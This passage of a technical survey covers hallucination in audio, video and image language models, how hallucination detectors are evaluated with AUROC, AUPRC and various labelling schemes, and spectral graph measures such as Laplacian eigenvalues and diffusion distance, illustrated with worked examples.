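Kimi-Audio's first two scores add up to 100%. If the first set asks only about sounds that are present, a model that said "yes" 94% of the time regardless of the recording would get the same scores. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio don't have this problem, so not all newer models have the strong "yes" bias of 2024.

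Gemini-2.5-Flash scored low for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues report that it often refused to answer, and they count unnecessary refusals as hallucinations. But a refusal makes no claim about the recording, so it doesn't meet their own definition. Some of the music results also look unreliable. On the order of two musical sounds, three models scored exactly 100% and two exactly 0%, which probably reflects the answer format or a lopsided answer key more than how well the models process music.

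Soi and colleagues tested this kind of scoring by having people examine 1,000 responses to questions from HalluAudio and 1,000 to questions from an earlier benchmark, AHa-Bench. In both sets, people found far fewer hallucinations than the original scoring did, because it had penalised models for admitting uncertainty or giving incomplete answers.

Their own benchmark has 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 clips. Half are about the recording and contain a false assumption, such as asking how many times a cat meows in a clip that has only a doorbell. The other half ask for facts beyond the recording, such as who made it and with which microphone. A model can avoid hallucinating by correcting the assumption or saying that it can't tell. The first three columns below show the percentage of hallucinated answers to questions about the recording, and the last column covers both halves:

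| Model | Music | Everyday sounds | Speech | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 56.8 | 50.6 | 37.2 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.6 | 62.6 | 9.5 | 36.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 70.5 | 71.8 | 30.9 | 50.5 |
| MiMo-Audio | 87.2 | 84.5 | 63.9 | 74.8 |

MiMo-Audio correctly rejected 95% of random sounds in HalluAudio, but hallucinated in 84.5% of its answers here when a question about everyday sounds contained a false assumption. Khayatan and colleagues found a similar gap with images. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, rarely hallucinated on such questions about speech, where the spoken words can contradict the assumption, but usually did when they were about music or everyday sounds.

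Like the rates for UniHall's altered questions, these rates aren't estimates for ordinary use. They also depend on a language model that judges each answer against a written description of the clip, without access to the audio. If the description leaves out a correct detail, the model may count that detail as invented.

Models seem to hallucinate partly because they rely on patterns learned from text. To counter this, audio-aware decoding lowers the scores of words that the model would also predict without the recording. *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding* (2025) introduced the method and tested it on Kuan and colleagues' questions. In Soi and colleagues' tests, it reduced Kimi-Audio's overall rate from 50.5% to 32.8%, but Qwen2.5-Omni's only from 36.1% to 35.9%. Training data may also matter. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language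 Models* (2025) describes a benchmark, CMM, on which models falsely reported objects and events that were overrepresented in their training data.

### Sounds inferred from the picture

With video, the picture can suggest a sound that isn't in the soundtrack. In *AVHBench*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2024) asked six models 2,290 questions of the form "Is [object] making sound in the audio?" The object was always visible, but it was making a sound in only half of the cases. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" every time. PandaGPT did best, at 61.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

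All six models did better on the same questions without the picture, but PandaGPT rose only to 64.1%, and LTU, a model that takes only audio, scored 67.2%. The picture therefore caused some of the errors, but most remained without it. In the reverse test, the models had to say whether an audible object was also visible, and PandaGPT again did best, at 58.5%.

PandaGPT and Video-LLaMA had no audio in their training, so their scores are a poor basis for judging newer models. Training Video-LLaMA on audio captions and about 88,000 questions like those in the test raised its score from 50.2% to 77.3%. The retrained model still scored higher without the picture, at 81.1%.

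### Speech from silence and noise

The best-known cases of invented speech come from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used it in spring 2023 to transcribe 13,140 short recordings from interviews. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers ran each recording twice, then checked by hand the transcripts that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said.

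Whisper invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence or a made-up illness. The true rate of invented text was probably higher than 1.4%, because the method misses any that was the same in both runs.

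The hallucination rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that pauses are partly responsible, since 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the others. But among speakers with aphasia, the share without voice was only slightly higher in recordings with invented text (42.4%) than in those without (40.6%), so pauses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

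By December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings. Services from five other companies invented none on the same recordings, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, the comparison was unfair to Whisper because the researchers had selected the recordings on which it failed.

Invented speech is easier to measure in recordings that contain no speech, because the correct transcript is empty. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found that certain phrases kept recurring in Whisper's transcripts, so they compiled a list of these phrases and removed them. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of the non-speech recordings in the 2025 study.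 In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on a different set of recordings. They reduced the rate to 27.3% by adjusting the encoder's internal activations, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

Newer speech recognition systems have the same problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, tested four other systems on recordings of noise. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the recordings, and a fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio did so for 35.5%. The paper's own system, trained to detect when the signal is too uncertain to transcribe, produced text for 4.5%.

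## How a hallucination detector is tested

CHAIR, POPE and similar tests measure how often a model hallucinates across a whole set of images or recordings, but a detector has to judge each output separately, usually for images that nobody has labelled. To test a detector, researchers collect a model's outputs on images that do have labels and mark each output as hallucinated or faithful. They then score each output with the detector and check whether the hallucinated ones have higher scores.

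### AUROC and AUPRC

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated outputs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three faithful outputs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated output with a faithful one. The hallucinated output has the higher score in five of them, and the exception is the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.7. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs in the right order, here 5/6 or 0.83. If $s_h$ is the score of a random hallucinated output and $s_f$ that of a random faithful one,

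$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_h > s_f) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_h = s_f)$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so computing it doesn't require a threshold above which an output counts as hallucinated, although using the detector to block or correct outputs does.

The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) measures how many false alarms the detector raises to catch the hallucinations. If the threshold is just below 0.9, the detector flags only one output, a hallucinated one, and has a precision of 1. To catch the hallucination at 0.4, it also has to flag the faithful output at 0.7, which lowers its precision to 2/3. The AUPRC is usually calculated as the average of the precision at each hallucinated output, which is also 0.83 here, by coincidence.

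When hallucinations become rarer, the AUPRC can fall while the AUROC stays the same. If there are ten faithful outputs at each of the three scores instead of one, the detector still gets 50 of 60 pairs right, so its AUROC is still 0.83. But catching the second hallucination now also means flagging ten faithful outputs, so precision at that point is 2/12 and the AUPRC falls to 0.58. In a large sample, random scores have an AUPRC about equal to the share of outputs that are hallucinated, which has dropped from 40% to 6% in this example. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret without the hallucination rate.

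### Tokens, objects and whole answers

The AUPRC also depends on whether objects or words are labelled. For a photograph with no dog, the caption "A grey cat and a dog sleep on a sofa" has one hallucinated object out of three and one hallucinated word out of ten. If every caption were like this, random scores would have an AUPRC of 0.33 with object labels and 0.10 with word labels.

Labels for whole answers suit visual question answering, where an answer is often one word. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) uses them to train and test its detector on several question-answering datasets. Such labels are less useful for a long caption because they don't show which part is wrong.

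Most tests on captions label objects. A name like "refrigerator" can take several tokens, so these tests usually use the score of the first token. They also usually ignore later mentions of the same object. Token labels are the most detailed, and a system needs token-level detection to correct a caption as the model writes it. *HalLoc* provides token labels for 150,000 samples of question answering, instruction following and captioning.

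Accuracy can be misleading when detectors are tested on token labels. *Beyond the Global Scores* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 90% accuracy for a detector that combines hidden states with statistics about individual image patches. If one word in ten were hallucinated, as in the example caption, a detector that labeled every word faithful would also be 90% accurate.

### Where the labels come from

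CHAIR can label any caption of a COCO image automatically, but its mistakes distort a detector's score. It often counts the colour "orange" as a hallucinated fruit, for example. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed that word and others like it before comparing detectors. VQA accuracy can be a fraction, such as the 0.6 for "sofa" in the earlier example, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff below which an answer counts as a hallucination.

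Human annotators can judge attributes and relations that COCO's labels don't cover. In *Seeing is Believing*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three people check each of 3,000 descriptions against its image for the R²-HalBench benchmark, and used the majority verdict. Using a language model to check whether an answer matches a reference answer is cheaper.

Errors in the labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Random errors pull the AUROC toward 0.5, but if the labels are wrong more often for long answers, a detector whose score rises with length can get a higher AUROC by predicting the labelling mistakes.

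### Word overlap and answer length

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) found this problem in text-only models. It tested six detectors on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to questions from three datasets. Much of the earlier work had labelled answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, and computes the F1 score of that overlap. A common rule counts an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3.

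This rule penalises full sentences. If the reference is one word and a correct answer contains it among $n$ different words, the precision is $1/n$ and the recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{n} \times 1}{\frac{1}{n} + 1} = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

Some tests label an answer a hallucination if its word-overlap F1 score against a reference answer is below 0.3. When the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it is correct. For example, if the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813", a correct 12-word sentence that includes the date scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it counts as correct.

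Janiak and colleagues then replaced these labels with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, Mistral's measured accuracy rose from 7.8% to 39.0%, although its answers had not changed. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, for prompts without example answers. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers, and EigenScore uses the eigenvalues of those answers' hidden states.

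| Score | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judge | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Answer length | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.790 | 0.643 |

With word-overlap labels, answer length predicted hallucinations better on average than any of the six detectors, for both models. With the judge's labels, it lost most of this advantage, but for Mistral it still did nearly as well as EigenScore. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so much of its apparent success may have come from length.

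The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. The score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is a 31% drop when measured against the old score, but the paper's percentage is relative to the new one. The effect also depended on the model, since perplexity and semantic entropy scored slightly higher for Llama with the new labels. Putting five example answers in the prompt narrowed most of the gaps, probably because the models then copied the short format of the references.

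Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length still had an AUROC of about 0.64 under the judge's labels, so its predictive power isn't only a labelling artefact. A detector that requires ten extra answers and an eigenvalue calculation should do better than a word count.

The judge makes mistakes too. Three people who checked 200 of Mistral's answers disagreed with 26% of the judge's hallucination labels and 60% of ROUGE's. Janiak and colleagues chose answers on which the two labels conflicted, so these rates don't apply to the whole dataset. The labels can't have conflicted on all 200 answers, although an appendix implies that they did. The judge and ROUGE each reportedly caught 95.7% of the real errors, but if their labels always conflicted, only one of them could have caught each error.

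### Token probability and contextual embeddings

The simplest detectors for multimodal models use only the next-word probabilities. Negative log-likelihood is $-\log p$ for the word the model chose. Entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ over the whole vocabulary, and it measures how spread out the probabilities are, regardless of which word the model chose. In the earlier example with "laptop", "dog" and "cushion", the negative log-likelihood is 1.4 for "dog" (24%) and 0.4 for "laptop" (67%), but the entropy is 0.8 for both. Neither score requires training. In *Leveraging NTPs for Efficient Hallucination Detection in VLMs*, Azachi, Eliyahu and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier on next-token probabilities.

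A low probability can mean that the model was choosing between two correct words, such as "sofa" and "couch", so other untrained detectors check whether the word matches the image. Veikherman and colleagues used an earlier method, the logit lens, which runs the image patches' hidden states through the output head and looks for the answer's word in the results. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) shows the method's weakness with a picture of someone in a green jacket. If the model wrongly says the person's hair is green, the logit lens still finds "green" in the picture because of the jacket, and accepts the answer.

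Their own method, ContextualLens, uses the hidden states of the answer's tokens, which have already taken in information from the question. It averages these hidden states at one layer to get a vector $h_{\text{ans}}$, then compares this with the hidden state $h_j$ of every image patch at a chosen layer:

$$\text{confidence} = \max_j \cos(h_{\text{ans}}, h_j)$$

If no patch resembles the answer, the confidence is low and the answer is probably hallucinated. Phukan and colleagues tested this on HQH, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. These are the average precision scores for Qwen2-VL-7B on five of the seven kinds of question:

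| Kind of question | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparisons | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Actions | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Relations | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Counts | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

Random scores already get 0.804 on counts, so a score of 0.889 on counts can't be compared directly with 0.685 on comparisons. Output probability did better on counts because no image patch looks like the word "two". With the other model, InternLM-XComposer2, output probability also did better on reading text, with 0.856 against 0.772.

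ContextualLens needs no training, but it needs labelled examples to choose which two layers to use. Phukan and colleagues used 250 examples of each kind of question to choose them, and tested on another 250. For InternLM-XComposer2, they also tried choosing the layers for each kind of question using only examples of the other kinds. Most scores hardly changed, but the score for questions about reading text fell to 0.744.

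### Position in the caption

With captions, the counterpart of answer length is how late an object appears. Zheng and colleagues reported that invented objects came after real ones 71% of the time, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71 for a detector that uses only position.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compared position with seven untrained detectors on captions that six models generated for 5,000 COCO images. They used CHAIR labels and counted only the first mention of each object. The detectors included Internal Confidence, which is a logit-lens method, and GLSim, which compares an object's hidden state with those of the image patches and the end of the prompt. They also included SVAR, which adds up the attention from the object's token to the image, and PAS, which adds up its attention to the earlier words of the caption.

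| Detector | LLaVA-1.5-13B, AUROC | Qwen3-VL-8B, AUROC | Six models, mean AUROC | Six models, mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.214 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.410 |
| Entropy | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.481 |
| ContextualLens | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.732 | 0.434 |
| GLSim | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.795 | 0.493 |
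| SVAR | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| PAS | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| Position | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

For LLaVA-1.5-13B, relative position has a higher AUROC than every detector. A spectral detector tested on captions like these therefore has to beat about 0.80, rather than the 0.50 expected by chance. Position is a weaker signal for the newer models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, SVAR beats relative position by 0.05, and for Gemma-4-E4B, GLSim reaches 0.802, compared with 0.727 for relative position.

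A detector's scores can correlate with an object's position in a caption without depending on it, so Chen, Yang and colleagues tested for dependence by editing LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions. For objects in the fifth sentence or later, they either deleted all the earlier sentences or replaced them with neutral text unrelated to the image. Both changes remove the meaning of those sentences, but only deletion moves the object much nearer the start. By this comparison, position explained about 98% of the drop in PAS scores after deletion, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for ContextualLens.

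Another test replaced each image with a blank grey one but kept the original captions and labels. A detector that uses the image should then fail. For this model, negative log-likelihood, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, while SVAR and PAS hardly changed, even though SVAR measures attention to the image.

Position may predict hallucinations in ordinary captions because models mention large, obvious objects first and small, difficult ones later. When the researchers asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to start with the smallest and least obvious things, position, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. Missing COCO labels could also explain some of position's usual success, though Chen, Yang and colleagues report that their results held up in checks for labelling noise.

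The weaker detectors still provide useful information. Position alone had an AUPRC of 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, and adding SVAR and PAS raised this only to 0.53. Adding ContextualLens and GLSim raised it to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and the two probability scores to 0.71. The full combination had an AUROC of 0.89, but it was a trained detector, because the researchers fitted its weights to labelled objects from another 5,000 images.

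### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from labelled outputs how to turn a model's internal numbers into a score. It is usually more accurate than an untrained one on data similar to its training data, but it can also learn shortcuts and labelling errors.

*HalluShift++* (Nath, Basu and colleagues, 2025) divides a description into chunks that name an object, an attribute or a relation. It computes 74 features from the model's internal states and output, including how similar early and late hidden states are, how concentrated attention is, and how confident the model is. It adds the chunk's length, its position among the chunks, and the number of chunks in the description. A small neural network then classifies the chunk as correct or as one of three kinds of hallucination.

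HalluShift++ had an AUROC between 0.836 and 0.917 for eight models on COCO images, and between 0.828 and 0.965 on a dataset from the LLaVA project. The original HalluShift, designed for text-only models, got 0.517 to 0.658 on COCO. The two methods differ in more than their features, because the original labels whole responses. In a separate test, HalluShift++ scored 0.612 without chunks and 0.847 with all three kinds of chunks.

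The most important feature for the best-performing model was the chunk's relative position, with an importance of 0.214. The number of chunks was second, with 0.031, and the highest-ranked internal signal, average perplexity, had 0.018. Nath and colleagues don't report how well position alone predicts hallucination. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO, HalluShift++ has an AUROC of 0.847, the same as Chen, Yang and colleagues got for that model from relative position alone. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different labels and caption lengths, but the results give little evidence that the 74 features help much with this model.

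Other trained detectors use the hidden states more directly. *TruthPrInt* (2025) uses the hidden state just before the model writes an object's name, so it can flag a hallucination one token early. It reports that its detector transfers to other datasets and models. *VIB-Probe* (2026) trains on the outputs of attention heads from many layers and compares detectors by AUPRC on six benchmarks. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) trains classifiers on the hidden states of two Qwen3-VL models to mark hallucinated passages. The classifiers improved considerably when they were also given a compressed version of the image tokens' hidden states.

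*HALP* predicts whether an answer will be hallucinated before the model starts writing it. Its AUROC reached 0.93 for Gemma-3-12B, Phi-4-VL and Molmo-7B, usually with late-layer hidden states from the end of the question. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, features from the image encoder worked best, with an AUROC of about 0.79. Because the prediction is made before the answer is written, the answer's length can't directly affect it. But the data come from six benchmarks, and if the error rate differs between them, a classifier could do well by recognising which benchmark a question came from.

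### A model's own outputs and other models' outputs

Detectors that use a model's internal states ideally run on text which that model wrote, but many labelled datasets contain text from other models. Researchers can still feed this text through the model they are studying and record its hidden states and attention maps. However, because the model did not write the text, a low token probability, for example, may reflect an unfamiliar writing style rather than a hallucination.

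*UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph whose nodes are image patches, question tokens and answer tokens, each with its hidden state at one layer. The edges are the strongest attention weights leading to each answer token. A graph neural network passes information along the edges, a second network processes the layout of the patches, and a third processes the answer tokens in order. UniProbe then outputs a hallucination probability for each answer token. It learns how to use the graph's connections from data labelled token by token, and doesn't compute any eigenvalues. The multimodal model itself stays unchanged.

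UniProbe's training data come from benchmarks such as HalLoc and contain other models' answers, so Samuel and colleagues adapt the detector to its host model. They have the host model caption a small set of images from the Objects365 dataset, use CHAIR to label the objects in the captions automatically, and train UniProbe further on these labeled captions. This fits the detector to the kind of text it will check, but it may also learn CHAIR's mistakes.

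On POPE, UniProbe's F1 for detecting object hallucinations was 63.1%, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier detector. These scores aren't comparable with the POPE F1 for a model's yes/no answers. Samuel and colleagues also built a version that checks each token as the model writes and makes it choose again if the hallucination probability is too high. This reduced object hallucinations by up to 55% and took only 6% longer than ordinary generation. Position would be a particularly useful baseline for UniProbe because one of its networks processes the answer in order.

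A separate checker avoids the mismatch because it doesn't use the internal states of the model that wrote the text. VBackChecker, from Guo and colleagues, is a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model that tries to find what a description refers to in the image. It either outlines the matching pixels or rejects the description and explains what is wrong. Its training data include 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 false ones, which other models made by altering correct descriptions.

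Guo and colleagues tested it on R²-HalBench, whose descriptions come from 18 models:

| Checker | Overall accuracy | Hallucinated descriptions rejected | Faithful descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VBackChecker | 62.5% | 64.1% | 60.9% |
| FaithScore | 59.3% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 63.9% | 31.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o, with explanation | 68.3% | 53.8% | 81.6% |

About half of the descriptions are hallucinated, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. VBackChecker outputs yes or no instead of a graded score, so its AUROC is the average of the last two columns, 0.625. That is well below the figures for COCO captions, but this task is harder because the descriptions average 16 words and a single wrong colour or position makes a description count as hallucinated.

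VBackChecker's accuracy on POPE is 99.3% when the absent objects are random and 70.3% when they are plausible. On R²-HalBench, its accuracy ranges from 46.2% for descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-13B to 73.7% for those by Fuyu-8B. With roughly 170 descriptions per model, chance could move each figure by about 7 points either way, which is too little to explain the whole range. A checker's accuracy on one model's outputs is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another's, even when the checker is separate from both models.

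## What the eigenvalues of a graph measure

Some detectors, such as EigenScore, compute eigenvalues from the hidden states of several answers to the same question. Others compute them from a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted links called edges. The nodes might be the tokens of a caption, with edge weights taken from an attention map. The eigenvalues of a matrix built from these weights measure how well connected the graph is and how quickly something would spread across it.

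### The Laplacian of a three-node graph

Suppose the graph has three nodes: the image region that shows the grey cat, the word "cat" and the word "dog". The region has a strong edge to "cat" (weight 0.9) and a weak edge to "dog" (weight 0.1). The two words have related meanings, so the edge between them has a weight of 0.5. These weights are made up for illustration, so the results calculated from them are not experimental findings.

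A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, which is 1.0 for the region, 1.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog". The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and $W$ contains the edge weights. With the nodes in the order region, "cat", "dog",

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & -0.9 & -0.1 \\ -0.9 & 1.4 & -0.5 \\ -0.1 & -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

A vector $u$ is an eigenvector of $L$ if multiplying it by $L$ only rescales it, so that $Lu = \lambda u$. The scaling factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. For this matrix, $\lambda$ has to satisfy $\lambda(\lambda^2 - 3\lambda + 1.77) = 0$, which gives 0, about 0.81 and about 2.19. The eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, are:

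| Eigenvalue | Image region | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.79 |
| 2.19 | 0.58 | −0.79 | 0.21 |

*The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs* (Shuman, Narang and colleagues, 2012) compares the eigenvalues to the frequencies of a sound wave. An eigenvector with a low eigenvalue varies slowly across the graph, so nodes joined by a strong edge have similar values. In the second row, the region and "cat" are both positive and "dog" is negative. In the third row, the region and "cat" have opposite signs despite the strong edge between them.

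### Dirichlet energy

A graph signal assigns one number to each node. The Dirichlet energy of a signal $x$ measures how much it varies along the edges:

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}(x_i - x_j)^2$$

An edge adds a lot to the energy if its weight is large and the values at its ends are far apart. If the region and "cat" have the value 1 and "dog" has 0, the energy is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. If the region and "dog" have the value 1 and "cat" has 0, it is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. When every value is 0 or 1, the energy is the total weight of the edges between the nodes with value 1 and the nodes with value 0. This is a weighted version of a result in *Intro to spectral graph theory, Laplacian and its eigenvalues* (Bun, 2022).

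Hidden states are vectors, so each coordinate is a separate signal. *Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026), which studies mathematical proofs in text-only models, adds up the energy over all the coordinates. The total is low when tokens with strong attention between them have similar hidden states.

Papers use "smoothness" for measures that run in opposite directions. Researchers in signal processing often use it for $x^\top L x$, although this is higher for rougher signals, and *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) suggests that "anti-smoothness" would be a better name. *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Noël, 2025) defines a "smoothness index" as the energy divided by the signal's squared length, so a higher index means a rougher signal. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) defines "smoothness" as 1 minus the ratio of the energy to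 its maximum, so a higher value means a smoother signal. For the two signals above, the smoothness index is 0.30 and 0.70, while the *Geometry of Reason* measure is 0.86 and 0.68.

Both papers also use a "high-frequency energy ratio", which defines energy differently. It is the share of the signal's squared length that belongs to eigenvectors above a chosen cutoff, without weighting them by their eigenvalues.

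### The Courant-Fischer bounds

Doubling every value in a signal quadruples its Dirichlet energy. To compare signals of different sizes, one can divide the energy by the squared length, which gives the Rayleigh quotient:

$$R(x) = \frac{x^\top L x}{x^\top x}$$

For an eigenvector, the Rayleigh quotient equals the eigenvalue. The Courant-Fischer theorem goes further and defines the eigenvalues through this quotient. The lowest possible quotient is 0, which a constant signal has because it doesn't vary along any edge. The second eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, is the lowest quotient among signals at right angles to the constant one, meaning those whose values sum to zero. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the highest quotient of any signal. Every zero-sum signal therefore satisfies the bounds that *Learning Time-Varying Graph Signals via Koopman* (2025) states for a connected graph:

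$$\lambda_2 \lVert x \rVert^2 \le x^\top L x \le \lambda_{\max} \lVert x \rVert^2$$

In the example, the quotient of any zero-sum signal lies between 0.81 and 2.19. These limits depend only on the graph, so they can't show whether "cat" or "dog" is the hallucinated word.

### The second eigenvalue and connectedness

The second eigenvalue is called the Fiedler value or algebraic connectivity. It is zero if the graph consists of pieces with no edges between them, and positive otherwise. More generally, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of pieces, as von Luxburg proves in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007). If "dog" lost both its edges, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0 and 1.8.

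The second eigenvalue depends on how the weight is distributed as well as on the total. If all three edges had a weight of 0.5, the total would still be 1.5, but the second eigenvalue would rise from 0.81 to 1.5. It is lower in the original graph because "dog" is only weakly connected to the rest. The second eigenvector also separates "dog" from the rest, since "dog" has the only negative entry.

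Von Luxburg describes using these signs to split a graph into two groups with little weight between them. The method is popular mainly because it is easy to compute. It has no general guarantee of quality, and on some large graphs its split is far worse than the best one. Even a good split wouldn't identify a hallucination by itself, because a correct word for a small background object could have weak connections to the rest of the caption.

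Comparing second eigenvalues between studies is also risky, because "graph Laplacian" can refer to several matrices. Doubling all the weights doubles every eigenvalue of $L = D - W$, so many researchers use the normalized Laplacian, $D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$, whose eigenvalues always lie between 0 and 2. For the three-node graph they are 0, 1.12 and 1.88. A detector that flags outputs with a second eigenvalue below 1 would flag this graph if it used $L$, but accept it if it used the normalized Laplacian.

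### The diffusion kernel

Another way to measure closeness on a graph is to imagine heat flowing along its edges, faster along those with more weight. The diffusion kernel describes where the heat is after a diffusion time $\tau$:

$$K_\tau = \exp(-\tau L) = \sum_i e^{-\tau\lambda_i}\, u_i u_i^\top$$

Suppose one unit of heat starts at the image region. At $\tau = 1$, 52% of it is still there, 34% has reached "cat" and 14% has reached "dog". After a long time, each node has a third of the heat.

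Each eigenvalue determines how quickly one pattern of unevenness disappears. At $\tau = 1$, the pattern with eigenvalue 0.81 keeps 45% of its original size, while the one with eigenvalue 2.19 keeps 11%. Shuman and colleagues point out that $\tau$ also sets a scale. When $\tau$ is small, the heat at a node depends mostly on its close neighbours, and as $\tau$ grows, more distant nodes also affect it.

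The kernel gives a squared diffusion distance between two nodes $a$ and $b$:

$$D_\tau^2(a,b) = K_\tau(a,a) + K_\tau(b,b) - 2K_\tau(a,b)$$

This distance is small when heat passes easily between the nodes. For the region and "cat" at $\tau = 1$, it is 0.519 + 0.423 − 2 × 0.337, or about 0.27. For the region and "dog", it is about 0.85, so "cat" is closer to the region, as it should be.

### Why "energy" can rank the words backwards

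The diffusion distance can also be written in terms of a contrast, "word minus image". This is a signal with 1 at the word, −1 at the image region and 0 at the remaining node. One can calculate the Dirichlet energy of the same contrast:

$$\text{"cat"}: \quad 0.9 \times 2^2 + 0.1 \times 1^2 + 0.5 \times 1^2 = 4.2$$

$$\text{"dog"}: \quad 0.9 \times 1^2 + 0.1 \times 2^2 + 0.5 \times 1^2 = 1.8$$

"Cat" scores higher on this measure, even though it is the word that fits the picture. A detector that treated high Dirichlet energy of the contrast as a sign of hallucination would wrongly flag "cat".

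This is because the contrast puts opposite values at the region and the word, and a difference adds more to the energy when the edge is stronger. For any two nodes, the energy of the contrast is the sum of their degrees plus twice the weight of the edge between them. Strengthening the edge between the region and "cat" from 0.9 to 1.0 would raise the energy from 4.2 to 4.6. It would also let heat pass more easily between them, which reduces the diffusion distance. At $\tau = 0$ the squared diffusion distance is 2 for every pair of nodes, and it starts to fall at a rate equal to the Dirichlet energy of the contrast, so two nodes with a high-energy contrast quickly become close.

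The same explanation can be given in terms of eigenvectors. The contrast for "cat" has a squared component of 0.13 along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.81 and 1.87 along the one with eigenvalue 2.19. For "dog" the two values are swapped. Each measure in the table is a sum of the squared components, each weighted by a factor that depends on its eigenvalue. Dirichlet energy gives more weight to large eigenvalues, and the distances give more weight to small ones.

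| Measure | Factor for eigenvalue λ | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy | λ | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Rayleigh quotient | λ/2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Squared diffusion distance, τ = 1 | exp(−λ) | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Squared diffusion distance, τ = 2 | exp(−2λ) | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Commute distance | 3/λ | 3.1 | 7.1 |

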